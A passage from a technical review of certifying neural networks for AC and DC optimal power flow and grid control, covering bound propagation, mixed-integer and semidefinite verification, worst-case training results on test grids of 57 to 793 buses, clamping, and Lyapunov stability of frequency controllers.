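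The same approach works without a neural network. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) writes a DC-OPF problem with outage constraints as a sequence of linear maps and nonlinear steps. It then bounds the optimal value the way a verifier bounds a neural network's output.

### Setpoint networks and voltage networks

Of the two dispatch designs that Giraud and colleagues compare, the setpoint network outputs the active power $p_g$ and voltage magnitude $V_g$ of each generator, and the voltage network outputs the real part $v^r$ and imaginary part $v^i$ of every bus voltage:

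$$\text{setpoint network: }(p_d,q_d)\mapsto(p_g,V_g),\qquad\text{voltage network: }(p_d,q_d)\mapsto(v^r,v^i).$$

A setpoint network relies on a power-flow solver to find the remaining voltages. The solver guesses them, calculates how far each bus is from power balance, corrects the guess, and repeats until the mismatch is negligible. Giraud and colleagues point out that this process has no closed-form graph through which bounds can be propagated. The number of rounds varies with the loads, and each round typically solves a system of equations whose coefficients depend on the current guess. A verifier can therefore prove limits on the network's own outputs, such as a generator's maximum power, but not on line flows or on voltages at buses without generators.

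The obstacle arises only in the AC model. In the DC model, line flows are a linear function of generation and load, so one extra linear layer replaces the solver.

A neural network that outputs voltages needs no solver, and the verifier can ignore most of its outputs when checking a single limit. For example, the current on a line depends on only four numbers, the real and imaginary parts of the voltages at its two ends.

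However, the predicted voltages generally don't balance the actual loads exactly. A change in a generator's output can make up the difference at its bus, but nothing can do so at a bus with only loads. Giraud and colleagues accept a total imbalance of up to 1%, but errors at different buses can cancel in the total. On a 793-bus grid, one of their voltage networks scored 98.7% for matching total active demand but only 84.9% for matching it bus by bus.

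This weakens certificates for voltage networks. Operators can apply the generator settings, but physics determines the other voltages, which may differ from the predicted ones. A proof that the predicted line flows stay within their limits applies to the actual flows only if a further argument bounds the mismatch and its effects. A setpoint network doesn't have this problem, because a converged power-flow solution balances every bus.

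Researchers have proposed ways to certify setpoint networks too. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) suggests leaving the voltages as unknowns. An optimisation solver would search over loads and voltages together for the worst line flow, with the power-flow equations as constraints, so it would need no formula for the voltages. The paper does not test this version. The equations can have several solutions for the same loads, so the bound might also cover states in which a real grid would never operate. Giraud and colleagues plan instead to compute certified enclosures, which are regions that provably contain the power-flow solution.

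Finding counterexamples is easier than proving that none exist. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) describes a search for inputs where a network predicts an acceptable voltage, but solving the power-flow equations gives a voltage that violates the limit by a chosen margin.

### Rectangular coordinates and the admittance matrix

Engineers write a bus voltage either in polar form, as a magnitude $V$ and an angle $\theta$, or in rectangular form, as $v^r=V\cos\theta$ and $v^i=V\sin\theta$. Polar form makes voltage limits simple to express because the magnitude is an output, but it also gives the power flows terms such as $V_iV_j\cos\theta_{ij}$, which multiply two magnitudes and a cosine. Giraud and colleagues chose rectangular form to avoid the trigonometric functions.

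The first step after the network is to multiply the voltages by the admittance matrix, whose real and imaginary parts $G$ and $B$ hold the line constants from the power-balance equations:

$$i^r=Gv^r-Bv^i,\qquad i^i=Bv^r+Gv^i .$$

This gives the current that enters the grid at each bus, and a similar matrix gives the current on each line. Both operations are linear, so they need no relaxation. The power at each bus then follows from products of voltages and currents:

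$$p=v^ri^r+v^ii^i,\qquad q=v^ii^r-v^ri^i .$$

Adding the load at the bus gives the generation that the predicted state requires.

Each product of a voltage component and a current component needs McCormick planes. If the voltage component varies by 0.12 pu and the current component by 2 pu, the gap between the upper and lower planes at the centre is 0.12 pu for that product alone. Tight bounds on power therefore depend on tight bounds on voltage and current.

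Suppose that the line in the two-bus grid has a reactance of 0.1 pu and no resistance. Reactance is the part of a line's opposition to current that comes from its magnetic field. If the network predicts voltages of $1$ at bus 1 and $0.997-0.075j$ at bus 2, where $j$ is the imaginary unit, the line current is

$$\frac{1-(0.997-0.075j)}{0.1j}=0.75-0.03j .$$

The line carries 0.75 pu of active power, the same as the largest flow in the DC example.

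### Bounds on magnitudes

Limits on voltage and current usually apply to the magnitude $|x|=\sqrt{(x^r)^2+(x^i)^2}$. Giraud and colleagues enclose it between two formulas that use only maxima, minima and absolute values. Let $a$ be the larger of $|x^r|$ and $|x^i|$, and $b$ the smaller. Then

$$\max\!\Big(a,\ \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\Big)\ \le\ |x|\ \le\ a+(\sqrt2-1)\,b .$$

A verifier can build both formulas from ReLUs. For the line current above, the true magnitude is 0.7506 pu, and the formulas give 0.750 and 0.762. If the current limit is 0.8 pu, the upper formula is accurate enough to prove that the current is within the limit at this point.

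The error depends on the angle of $x$. Both formulas are exact when one component is zero, and both are furthest off at 22.5 degrees, by about 8%. The average error is 5% for the upper formula and 3% for the lower one.

An error of 8% is large compared with the usual voltage limits. For a bus at exactly 1.0 pu with an angle of 22.5 degrees, the upper formula gives 1.08 pu, so it can't be used to prove that the voltage stays within a limit of 1.06 pu. Splitting the problem into smaller cases doesn't help, because the error is in the formula. Giraud and colleagues use the formulas only during training, where speed matters more. For the final verification they apply α,β-CROWN to the nonlinear equations, where splitting does reduce the relaxation error.

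Comparing squares avoids the square root in the line limits. A current of 0.85 pu against a limit of 0.8 pu then counts as a violation of $0.85^2-0.8^2=0.0825$, although the actual excess is 0.05 pu. These violation figures are therefore not amounts of current.

### Error amplification on low-impedance lines

The admittance matrix can turn a small voltage error into a large current error. In the two-bus example, the current equals the voltage difference divided by 0.1, so an error of 0.01 pu in one voltage changes the current by 0.1 pu. That could raise it from 0.75 to 0.85 pu, which is over the limit.

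Some lines in standard test grids have far lower reactance. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with a reactance of $2\times10^{-4}$ pu, which makes the multiplier 5,000. A typical voltage error of 0.01 pu then becomes a current error of about 50 pu. At nominal voltage on a base of 100 megavolt-amperes, that is 5,000 megavolt-amperes, more than the total load on the 118-bus grid.

The verifier's bounds widen by the same factor. In a real grid, the two ends of such a line have almost identical voltages, but a voltage network predicts them as separate outputs. If the verifier can only bound each voltage to a separate range 0.01 pu wide, its bounds on the current run from about −50 to +50 pu. To keep the current error below 1 pu, the network must predict the voltage difference to within 0.0002 pu.

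Giraud and colleagues suggest predicting voltages at only some of the buses, which should make the calculation less sensitive. Another option is to merge the two buses in the grid model, but the certificate would then no longer cover the flow between them.

### Mixed-integer encoding

The first exact method for dispatch networks gave the whole problem to a general optimisation solver. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, expressed each ReLU $y=\max(0,z)$, with $\ell\le z\le u$ and $\ell<0<u$, through four linear inequalities and a variable $b$ that is either 0 or 1:

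$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,b,\qquad y\le z-\ell\,(1-b).$$

If $b=0$, the first and third inequalities force $y=0$. If $b=1$, the second and fourth force $y=z$. This is called the big-M encoding, after the constants (here $\ell$ and $u$) that switch constraints on and off. The constants must be large enough not to exclude any possible value, but smaller ones make the problem easier to solve.

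DC power flow adds only linear constraints, so the verification problem is a mixed-integer linear program. The solver maximises the violation by narrowing the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the maximum. If the bounds meet, the solver has found the exact worst-case violation and the loads that cause it. If it stops early, the upper bound is still valid.

Venzke and colleagues applied this to networks with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, on grids of up to 300 buses. Tightening the constants took 3.4 minutes on average, and computing the worst-case constraint violations took another 1.4. To save time, they fixed every neuron that was always on or always off in the training and test data, on average more than half of them, which weakens the claim of exactness. A neuron that never switches in 100,000 samples might still switch elsewhere in the operating set. Unless separate bounds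 rule this out, the computed worst case could be wrong.

AC power flow makes the problem much harder. With DC power flow, fixing all the binary variables leaves a linear program, which solvers handle easily. With AC, it leaves a non-convex quadratic problem, so the solver must also split the ranges of continuous variables such as voltages. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis cite an earlier search for the worst line-flow violation on a 39-bus grid that had not finished after five hours.

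Bound propagation with branch and bound has since replaced this encoding for larger networks. α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer formulation for small networks and computes the ranges $\ell$ and $u$ by bound propagation.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis made the quadratic problem more tractable by relaxing it to a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. Their networks take bus voltages $x$ and predict quantities such as power injections and line currents. The true value of each quantity is a quadratic function $x^{\mathsf T}M_ix$, so the largest underestimate by the network $\hat f_i$ is

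$$\max_x\ \big(x^{\mathsf T}M_ix-\hat f_i(x)\big).$$

The relaxation replaces every product $x_jx_k$ with a new variable $X_{jk}$, which makes the quadratic term linear. An exact version would require $X=xx^{\mathsf T}$. The relaxed version requires only that

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&x^{\mathsf T}\\x&X\end{bmatrix}$$

has no negative eigenvalues. It treats the binary variables of the ReLUs in the same way.

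On its own, this gives very loose bounds. The method tightens them with Sherali–Adams cuts, which it gets by multiplying pairs of valid inequalities, just as McCormick's inequalities come from multiplying the limits on two variables. For a small network on a 14-bus grid, 398 linear constraints produce 158,404 such products, too many to include. The method therefore solves the problem with a few cuts, adds the ones the solution violates most, and solves it again. In one run, 32 additional cuts were enough to enforce about 2,500 others.

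Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis also ran the commercial solver Gurobi on the original quadratic problem for the same amount of time. The table shows Gurobi's bound divided by the semidefinite bound, averaged over five buses, so values above 1 favour the semidefinite method.

| Grid | ReLUs in network | Ratio, active power | Ratio, reactive power | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 25 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 12 s |
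| 57-bus | 50 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.6–5.4 min |
| 118-bus | 75 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 13–14 min |
| 200-bus | 100 | 948.6 | 273.0 | 38–43 min |

The semidefinite bounds were usually tighter, but these networks had a single hidden layer and solution times rose steeply. The largest matrix had 599 rows, and Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis expected much larger ones to be impractical to solve. Numerical problems also kept the solver from converging properly in several tests.

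They gave three reasons for not using the neural network verifiers of the time. These tools were often inconclusive on problems with quadratic terms. They were designed for tiny changes to an input, whereas a grid operator needs a guarantee over the full range of loads. The tools also returned only a yes or no, without measuring the worst error. GenBaB has since dealt with the quadratic terms, and a binary search can find the worst error, but wide operating sets are still difficult.

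GPU-based bound propagation has largely replaced semidefinite programs for checking grid limits, but semidefinite programs still have more specialised uses. For example, *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses one to bound a neural network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input.

### Checking many limits in one run

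A large grid has hundreds or thousands of limits, and a separate proof for each takes time. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* combines them by computing the smallest safety margin inside the network. The method rests on the identity

$$\min(a,b)=a-\max(0,\,a-b),$$

which needs one ReLU. Extra layers compare the margins in pairs, then compare the smaller ones, and continue until one number remains. For $n$ limits this takes $n-1$ ReLUs. If the final number is positive for every input, the network respects all the limits.

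The 2023 experiments used a DC-OPF neural network with 1,000 ReLUs for a 300-bus grid. Each load could vary by 25% either way, and the property covered 68 generator limits. With the limits at their nominal values, α,β-CROWN found a violation in under 6 seconds and Gurobi in 35. With the limits raised by 20%, α,β-CROWN took 18 seconds to prove that no violation exists, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour.

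A combined margin shows whether any limit is violated, but not the worst-case violation of each. Giraud and colleagues need those figures, so they add a separate output for each type of constraint.

The 2023 work also proposed a way to include linear grid equations that the network doesn't compute itself. The method adds them to the bound with adjustable multipliers, much as β-CROWN does for split constraints. The user must supply ranges for additional variables such as phase angles. These ranges must cover every possible grid state for the proof to be valid, but making them too wide slows the calculation. The method was tested only on a four-bus grid with a four-ReLU network, without branching, and it proved two of six true properties. Voltage networks mostly don't need such constraints because they already output the grid state.

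### Binary search for the worst-case violation

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN answers yes-or-no questions, for example whether the violation is at most 1 pu everywhere in the operating set. Giraud and colleagues find the worst-case violation by asking a series of such questions. The search keeps a lower value $L$, initially zero, and an upper value $U$, and tests the midpoint each time:

- If the verifier proves that the violation never exceeds the midpoint, $U$ moves down to the midpoint.
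- If the verifier finds a counterexample, $L$ moves up to the violation at that input.
- If the verifier runs out of time, $L$ moves up to the midpoint and $U$ stays where it is.

The search stops when $U-L$ is small enough or the total time runs out, and returns $U$. Each question at least halves the interval, so narrowing it from 8 pu to 0.01 pu takes at most ten questions.

A timeout leaves $U$ sound because only a proof can lower it, but $L$ is no longer a true lower bound. Suppose the real worst case is 0.9 pu and the search starts with $U=8$. The verifier proves 4 and then 2, times out at 1, proves 1.5, and times out at 1.25. The search returns 1.5 pu and ends with a narrow interval, from 1.25 to 1.5 pu, that doesn't contain the real worst case.

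The starting value of $U$ must also be a proved bound, for example from one pass of bound propagation, because the search returns this value unchanged if every question times out.

Giraud and colleagues limited the search to 100 seconds for the 57- and 118-bus grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones. They report that, for many generator constraints, the search ran out of time before it converged. A large bound may therefore reflect the time limit as much as the network's behaviour.

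A large proved bound on violations can mean that the network performs badly or that the bound is loose. Users can tell which by comparing the bound with the worst violation found at an actual input. *E-Globe* (2026) describes a verifier that computes both. It optimises over real evaluations of the network to find bad inputs, and uses branch and bound to narrow the gap between the worst violation found and the proved bound. If the gap is small, the network itself needs improvement, but if it is large, more computing time might still produce a much better certificate.

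## What has been certified for dispatch and security networks

Published certificates for AC dispatch networks either cover a small range of loads and prove that violations stay below a chosen tolerance, or cover a wide range and give upper bounds on violations that are mostly well above zero. Security classifiers have fewer certificates, although verification research on power systems began with them.

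### Early results on classifiers and DC dispatch

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed was the first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems. They tested it on classifiers for grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses. Each classifier predicted either N-1 security or small-signal stability, which means that oscillations die out after a small disturbance. They encoded each classifier as a mixed-integer program and computed input regions in which its label could not change. The same method found adversarial examples, which are small input changes that produce a wrong label.

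For a state $x_0$ that the classifier labels insecure, the property is

$$f_{\text{insecure}}(x)-f_{\text{secure}}(x)>0\quad\text{for all }x\text{ with }\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon ,$$

where the two functions are the classifier's scores for each label. A proof establishes that the label is constant, but the label may still be wrong. If the true boundary between secure and insecure states runs through the box, a constant label is wrong on one side of it.

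The most dangerous error is labeling an insecure state secure. To rule it out, the verification problem must also include the true security margin $m(x)$, and the verifier must prove that the classifier outputs "insecure" wherever $m(x)<0$. The power-flow equations determine this margin for line and voltage limits. For transient stability, which concerns the seconds after a large fault, the margin depends on the solution of differential equations and rarely has a formula.

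Su and Zhao (2024) applied certification to surrogates for transient stability, which are neural networks that replace the simulation of a fault. A certificate for a surrogate bounds the network's output. It extends to the simulated grid only if someone also bounds the difference between the network's output and the simulation's. If that bound is estimated from test cases, the combined claim is statistical. Progress on such networks is hard to compare because they have no common benchmark. The 2026 verification competition had 30 benchmarks, and ml4acopf was the only one from power systems.

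In 2020, Venzke and colleagues used the mixed-integer encoding to compute worst cases for networks that predict DC-OPF dispatch. They bounded constraint violations, the distance between the predicted and optimal dispatch, and the resulting extra cost. The guaranteed worst cases were up to ten times as large as the worst ones found by sampling, and they occurred at the edges of the load range, where random samples seldom fall. The encoding is exact apart from the neurons they fixed, so most of this difference comes from real inputs that sampling missed. With bound propagation, loose bounds can also contribute to such a difference.

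### ml4acopf: small changes around a known solution

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory designed ml4acopf, the benchmark whose networks compute their own constraint violations. Ladner and colleagues list nine networks with 22 to 402 inputs. With an active and a reactive input for each load, that corresponds to 11 to 201 loads. The benchmark combines these networks with 23 specifications into 69 problems and allows an average of ten minutes for each.

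Every problem starts from a load profile for which AC-OPF has a feasible solution. The operating set is a small box around this profile. The verifier must show that violations of one of the four constraint types stay below a threshold throughout the box.

The designers chose the box sizes and thresholds by checking whether projected gradient descent could easily find a counterexample. This favours properties that are true, and it means the thresholds are not engineering limits. The designers acknowledge that the load changes don't exactly follow physical laws. A proof shows that the network's predictions don't suddenly get much worse near one good operating point.

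Small boxes can't realistically be combined to cover normal operation. If each box allows every input to vary by ±1% of its nominal value, covering the range from 60% to 100% of nominal takes 20 intervals per input, or about $4\times10^{28}$ boxes for 22 inputs.

On 23 problems from this benchmark, Shi and colleagues proved 22 properties with GenBaB and refuted the other. Without branching, they proved 16. The table shows results for all 69 problems in the 2025 and 2026 competitions. A dash means the tool has no listed result for that year.

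| Tool | Proved, 2025 | Refuted, 2025 | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 58 | 5 | 62 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 60 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 45 | 3 |
| PyRAT | 36 | 3 | 34 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 17 | 0 |
| NNV | 17 | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| n2v | – | – | 13 | 3 |
| SobolBox | 54 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

α,β-CROWN left six problems open in 2025 and only one in 2026. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that uses bound propagation with optimised slopes but never splits, proved 17. Most of the problems therefore need more than a single round of bounds. Agate, which is not in the table, solved nothing and received 15 penalties.

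SobolBox placed second on this benchmark in 2025 with 54 positive answers, but these came from sampling, not proofs. Many were probably correct, since α,β-CROWN proved 62 properties a year later, but an operator could not have relied on them as certificates. In 2026 SobolBox reported no proofs on the benchmark.

With one problem left open, ml4acopf can no longer measure much further progress. Wide load ranges are a harder test.

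### Training against the worst case

Giraud and colleagues let every load vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, on grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. For each grid they trained two versions of a setpoint network and a voltage network, one with ordinary training and one with an added penalty on the worst case. Every network has three hidden layers, with 75 to 100 neurons per layer in the setpoint networks and 100 to 250 in the voltage networks.

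The researchers generated 55,000 load scenarios per grid and used 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The loads in these scenarios have a correlation of 0.75, so they tend to rise and fall together. The certificates, however, treat each load as independent and cover cases where half the loads are at 60% and the other half at 100%, which this sampling almost never produces.

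Ordinary training compares the network's predictions with the solver's solutions and penalises any limit violation at the training samples. For voltage networks, it also penalises power that appears to come from buses without generators. Worst-case training adds a term that covers the whole operating set:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ordinary}}+\Lambda\sum_{c}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n=1}^{N_c}\overline\nu_{c,n}.$$

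$\overline\nu_{c,n}$ is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst violation of limit $n$ in class $c$, and $N_c$ is the number of limits in that class. The weight $\Lambda$ sets how much these bounds count relative to accuracy. For voltage networks, the classes are active generation, reactive generation, voltage and line current. For setpoint networks, the classes are only active generation and generator voltage, because the power-flow solver computes the other quantities.

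The two-bus grid shows how the extra term can help. Suppose the network sets the cheap generator to $d-\max(0,\,d-0.85)$, so the flow can reach 0.85 pu on a line with a limit of 0.8 pu. If all the training loads are below 0.8 pu, no sample violates the limit and the ordinary penalty is zero. A tight bound over the full range of loads reveals a violation of 0.05 pu. The bound depends on the constant 0.85, a network parameter, so gradient descent can reduce the violation.

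An earlier method from the same research group solved mixed-integer programs during training. It required several neural networks and a computationally demanding optimisation at every step, so it scaled poorly. Giraud and colleagues instead use plain CROWN, with fixed slopes and no splitting. Its bounds are loose, but they are fast to compute and differentiable with respect to the network's weights.

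The voltage networks train in stages over 1,000 passes through the data:

- For the first 50 passes, only the ordinary loss applies, so that the network learns approximate solutions.
- From pass 50, the loss includes the bounds on voltage and line current.
- From pass 300, it also includes the bounds on active and reactive generation.

This order matters because narrower ranges for voltage and current lead to tighter bounds on generation. After pass 300, the program rebuilds the relaxations every 50 passes to use the narrower ranges. At pass 500, it also sets half of the weights to zero, which can tighten the bounds further. The ordinarily trained networks are pruned the same way.

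For setpoint networks, the extra term adds almost no training time. For voltage networks, it adds 12% on the 57-bus grid and 42% on the 793-bus grid, where training took 28 hours instead of 20. Computations for the two largest grids had to run on CPUs because of memory limits and the need for higher numerical precision.

The worst-case penalty usually had little effect on cost. The largest decline was in the 300-bus voltage network's score for matching the optimal cost, which fell from 97.8% to 95.8%. The voltage networks produced a full grid state between 6,780 and 60,397 times as fast as the AC-OPF solver. The setpoint networks were only 40 to 140 times as fast, because they need a power-flow calculation.

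### The verified violations

After training, Giraud and colleagues bounded the worst-case violations with α,β-CROWN and binary search. The table shows the largest bound in each class, in per unit. The value before each arrow is for ordinary training, and the value after it is for worst-case training. The line figures are differences between squared currents.

| Grid | Active generation (setpoint network) | Active generation (voltage network) | Reactive generation (voltage network) | Generator voltage (setpoint network) | Voltage at all buses (voltage network) | Line current (voltage network) |
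|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 2.37 → 1.31 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 63.06 → 3.90 | 1.09 → 0.02 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 |
| 118-bus | 6.06 → 1.14 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 69.34 → 2.53 | 0.50 → 0.00 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
| 300-bus | 29.73 → 16.50 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 314.31 → 9.22 | 2.33 → 0.10 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793-bus | 38.86 → 4.11 | 3820 → 4.66 | 3559 → 6.72 | 2.83 → 0.09 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

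Every bound fell, some by a factor of several hundred. Giraud and colleagues state in their text that active generation violations for setpoint networks fell by at least 55%, but their figures show reductions of about 45% on the 57- and 300-bus grids, 81% on the 118-bus grid and 89% on the 793-bus grid. The stated 55% is close to the share of the violation that remained on the 57- and 300-bus grids.

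The study describes its results as the first complete verification of all operational constraints for large AC-OPF networks. "Verification" here means that the researchers computed a guaranteed bound for every class of constraint, not that the networks satisfy the constraints. After worst-case training, only two of the table's 24 bounds are zero: line current for the 57-bus voltage network and generator voltage for the 118-bus setpoint network. Even these could be as large as 0.005 before rounding.

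Some of the other bounds are too large for operational use. With voltage limits of 0.94 and 1.06 pu, a worst-case violation of 0.35 pu allows a voltage as low as 0.59 or as high as 1.41 pu. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may need to be smaller before wide deployment. On a base of 100 megavolt-amperes, the bound of 17.20 pu for active generation on the 300-bus grid is 1,720 megawatts. That grid has 69 generators and a nominal load of 23,847 megawatts, so an average generator supplies about 350 megawatts.

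Most bounds can be small even when the maximum is large. For the 118-bus voltage network, more than 70% of the generator bounds are below 0.5% of the unit's capacity, but the active-power bound for one generator is 10.83%. The training loss averages the bounds within each class, so it can fall even if a few limits remain badly violated. A loss based on the maximum would penalize those few violations more heavily.

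### Better networks or tighter bounds

The improvement could mean that the networks behave better in the worst case, that the verifier can bound them more tightly, or both. The violations found by sampling help distinguish these explanations. For the voltage networks, the next table compares the largest violation of an active generation limit among the 5,000 test cases with the verified bound.

| Grid | Ordinary: sampled | Ordinary: bound | Worst-case training: sampled | Worst-case training: bound |
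|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118-bus | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300-bus | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793-bus | 0.75 | 3820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the sampled value and the bound. On the 118-bus grid, it was between 1.21 and 70.98 pu with ordinary training and between 1.48 and 2.32 pu with worst-case training. These ranges overlap, so worst-case training may have greatly reduced the true worst case or increased it. The violations in the test set barely changed on most grids, but the largest one on the 57-bus grid tripled.

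The new bound would prove that the true worst case fell only if it were smaller than a violation that sampling had found in the ordinary network. None of the published figures meets this condition. The largest bounds for ordinary networks are physically meaningless. A violation of 3,820 pu is 382,000 megawatts, about 29 times the nominal load of the 793-bus grid. Giraud and colleagues attribute these values mainly to loose relaxations and to searches that ran out of time.

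They nevertheless conclude that worst-case training teaches the network the feasible region more precisely. The sampled violations give little support for this, but the experiments clearly show that the training makes networks much easier to verify. That is useful in itself, because an operator can plan around a bound of 2.32 pu when the worst known case is 1.48, but not around a bound of 70.98.

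On the larger grids, the bound is still well above the worst sampled violation, at about five times its size on the 300-bus grid and six times on the 793-bus grid. Part of this gap may be real violations that 5,000 samples missed, as in the DC results from 2020. The bound is also partly loose, since large bounds persisted for the voltage networks even when the researchers shrank the load range almost to a point.

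### Predicted loads and actual loads

The line and voltage results apply to the grid state that the voltage network predicts, which may not match the actual loads. Giraud and colleagues measured the match system-wide and load by load. The table shows the results for networks with worst-case training.

| Grid | System-wide, active | System-wide, reactive | Per load, active | Per load, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
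| 57-bus | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| 118-bus | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| 300-bus | 99.3% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| 793-bus | 98.7% | 97.5% | 84.9% | 72.0% |

The researchers state that their networks stay within the accepted system-wide imbalance of 1%, but the 793-bus network exceeds it, with imbalances of 1.3% for active power and 2.5% for reactive power. Its errors per load are much larger, at about 15% and 28%.

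Worst-case training made this mismatch worse on the largest grid. With ordinary training, agreement per load was 89.5% for active power and 81.7% for reactive power. The new loss term rewards predicted states that respect the limits, and a network can achieve this partly by predicting a state that serves slightly different loads. But agreement improved slightly on the 300-bus grid, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

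With a prediction error of 15%, a line can be overloaded even though its predicted flow was certified as within the limit. Suppose that bus 2 of the two-bus grid has no generator and a load of 0.85 pu. The network predicts voltages that correspond to a load of 0.75 pu, which is 88% of the actual load. A verifier can correctly prove that the predicted line flow of 0.75 pu is below the limit of 0.8 pu, but the real line has to deliver 0.85 pu, which is above it.

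Even the study's strongest result, the absence of line violations on the 57-bus grid, is proved only for the predicted flows, though it covers every combination of loads between 60% and 100%. The average error per load is 1.6% for active power, so the real flows are probably close to the predicted ones in typical cases. But an average over test cases is weak evidence about the worst case, and a line that the network loads to its limit has no margin for error.

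A verifier could also bound the mismatch. At a bus without a generator, the predicted voltages imply a power withdrawal, and the difference between this and the actual load is an algebraic function of the network's inputs and outputs. Giraud and colleagues penalise this difference at the training samples but leave it out of the worst-case term. The ml4acopf benchmark includes power balance among its properties, but only for small boxes and with a tolerance. Over a wide load range, the bound would involve the same products of voltages and currents as the generation limits, so it would probably be just as loose. The verifier would then have to work out how a mismatch of that size affects each line and voltage.

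Setpoint networks avoid this mismatch, but their line flows have no certificate. On the 300-bus grid, the largest line violation in the test set rose from 1.20 to 1.77 after worst-case training. The training penalty for setpoint networks doesn't include line flows, so it doesn't directly limit them.

### What clamping can repair

Giraud and colleagues consider the remaining generation violations less serious than those of lines and voltages. Operators control generator settings directly and can clamp them, which means replacing any value outside the permitted range by the nearest limit. For a generator with output $p$, the formula is

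$$\operatorname{clamp}(p)=p^{\min}+\max(0,\,p-p^{\min})-\max(0,\,p-p^{\max}).$$

Clamping a generator's setting to its limits takes only two ReLUs, so a verifier can treat it as one more layer. The clamped setting meets the limits for every input, including those outside the operating set. For this one property, clamping is better than a certificate obtained by training.

However, when clamping changes one generator's output, other generators have to offset the change. At a load of 1.2 pu, the original network for the two-bus grid sets the cheap generator to 0.75 pu, and the expensive generator supplies the other 0.45 pu. Suppose the cheap generator can produce only 0.70 pu. Clamping reduces its setting by 0.05 pu, so the expensive generator has to supply 0.50 pu. If the expensive generator's limit is 0.45 pu, clamping has moved the violation from one generator to the other.

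The same thing can happen on a larger scale. If a clamp removed 4.66 pu from one generator on the 793-bus grid, the other generators would have to supply another 466 megawatts. A standard power-flow calculation assigns the difference to a single generator, the slack generator. The physical balance determines that generator's output, so clamping the network's setting for it has no effect.

Clamping generation also changes the line flows. A certificate for a voltage network covers the flows that follow from the predicted voltages, which correspond to the generation before clamping. On the 57-bus grid, the verifier found no line violations but could not rule out a generation violation of 0.73 pu. Wherever the clamp acts, the line result no longer applies. If the generation bound were zero, the line result would still apply because the clamp would never act.

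Reactive power is harder to clamp than active power. Operators usually set the voltage at a generator's bus, and the generator's reactive output adjusts to maintain it. Once the output reaches its limit, the generator can't hold that voltage, and the voltages at nearby buses also change. Clamping the predicted reactive power doesn't account for these voltage changes.

Load-bus voltages and line flows cannot be clamped directly, because operators can influence them only by changing generation, transformer settings, topology or load. A certificate for a network with a clamp therefore has to cover both the clamp and the rule that redistributes the power. In the DC model this is straightforward. If the other generators share the difference in fixed proportions, both the rule and the resulting line flows are linear. In the AC model, the verifier again needs the solution of the power-flow equations.

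## Certificates for feedback controllers of frequency, voltage and inverters

Clamping is much less useful for a feedback controller than for a dispatch network, because a controller can keep every output within its limits and still make the grid unstable. The controller's certificate therefore has to cover whole trajectories.

In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear controller for a wind turbine that supports the frequency of a small grid. The controller learned to imitate near-optimal actions from an optimisation program. After a sudden load increase, it kept the first dip in frequency within the limit, but then the frequency diverged. When the researchers added a stability condition to the training, the controller handled the same dip and the frequency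 settled.

### A generator with one controller

Let $\omega$ be the deviation of the frequency from its nominal value in per unit, so that 0.01 pu is half a hertz on a 50-hertz grid. A generator with inertia $M$ and damping $D$, and a controller that withdraws the power $u(\omega)$, follow the equation

$$M\frac{d\omega}{dt}=-D\omega-u(\omega).$$

The Lyapunov function $V=\tfrac12M\omega^2$ is zero at the nominal frequency and positive everywhere else. Along any trajectory it changes at the rate

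$$\frac{dV}{dt}=M\omega\frac{d\omega}{dt}=-D\omega^2-\omega\,u(\omega).$$

If $u$ always has the same sign as $\omega$, neither term can be positive. The controller then withdraws power when the frequency is high and injects it when the frequency is low, and $V$ falls until the deviation is gone. The proof uses only the sign of the neural network's output, so it still holds after any retraining that preserves the sign.

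It does assume that the controller acts continuously. A digital controller measures the frequency at intervals and holds its output in between. Take $M=2$ seconds, which matches the diesel generators in Kamal and colleagues' microgrid, with $D=1$ and a measurement every 0.1 seconds. From one measurement to the next, the deviation changes approximately as

$$\omega_{t+1}=0.95\,\omega_t-0.05\,u(\omega_t).$$

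Suppose that $u=60\,\omega$, limited to 0.1 pu in either direction. The output has the right sign and stays within its limit, but the controller overcorrects. From almost any starting point, the frequency ends up jumping indefinitely between 0.13 hertz above and below nominal. The deviation shrinks at every step only if the ratio $u(\omega)/\omega$ stays between −1 and 39.

### Lyapunov conditions and invariant sets

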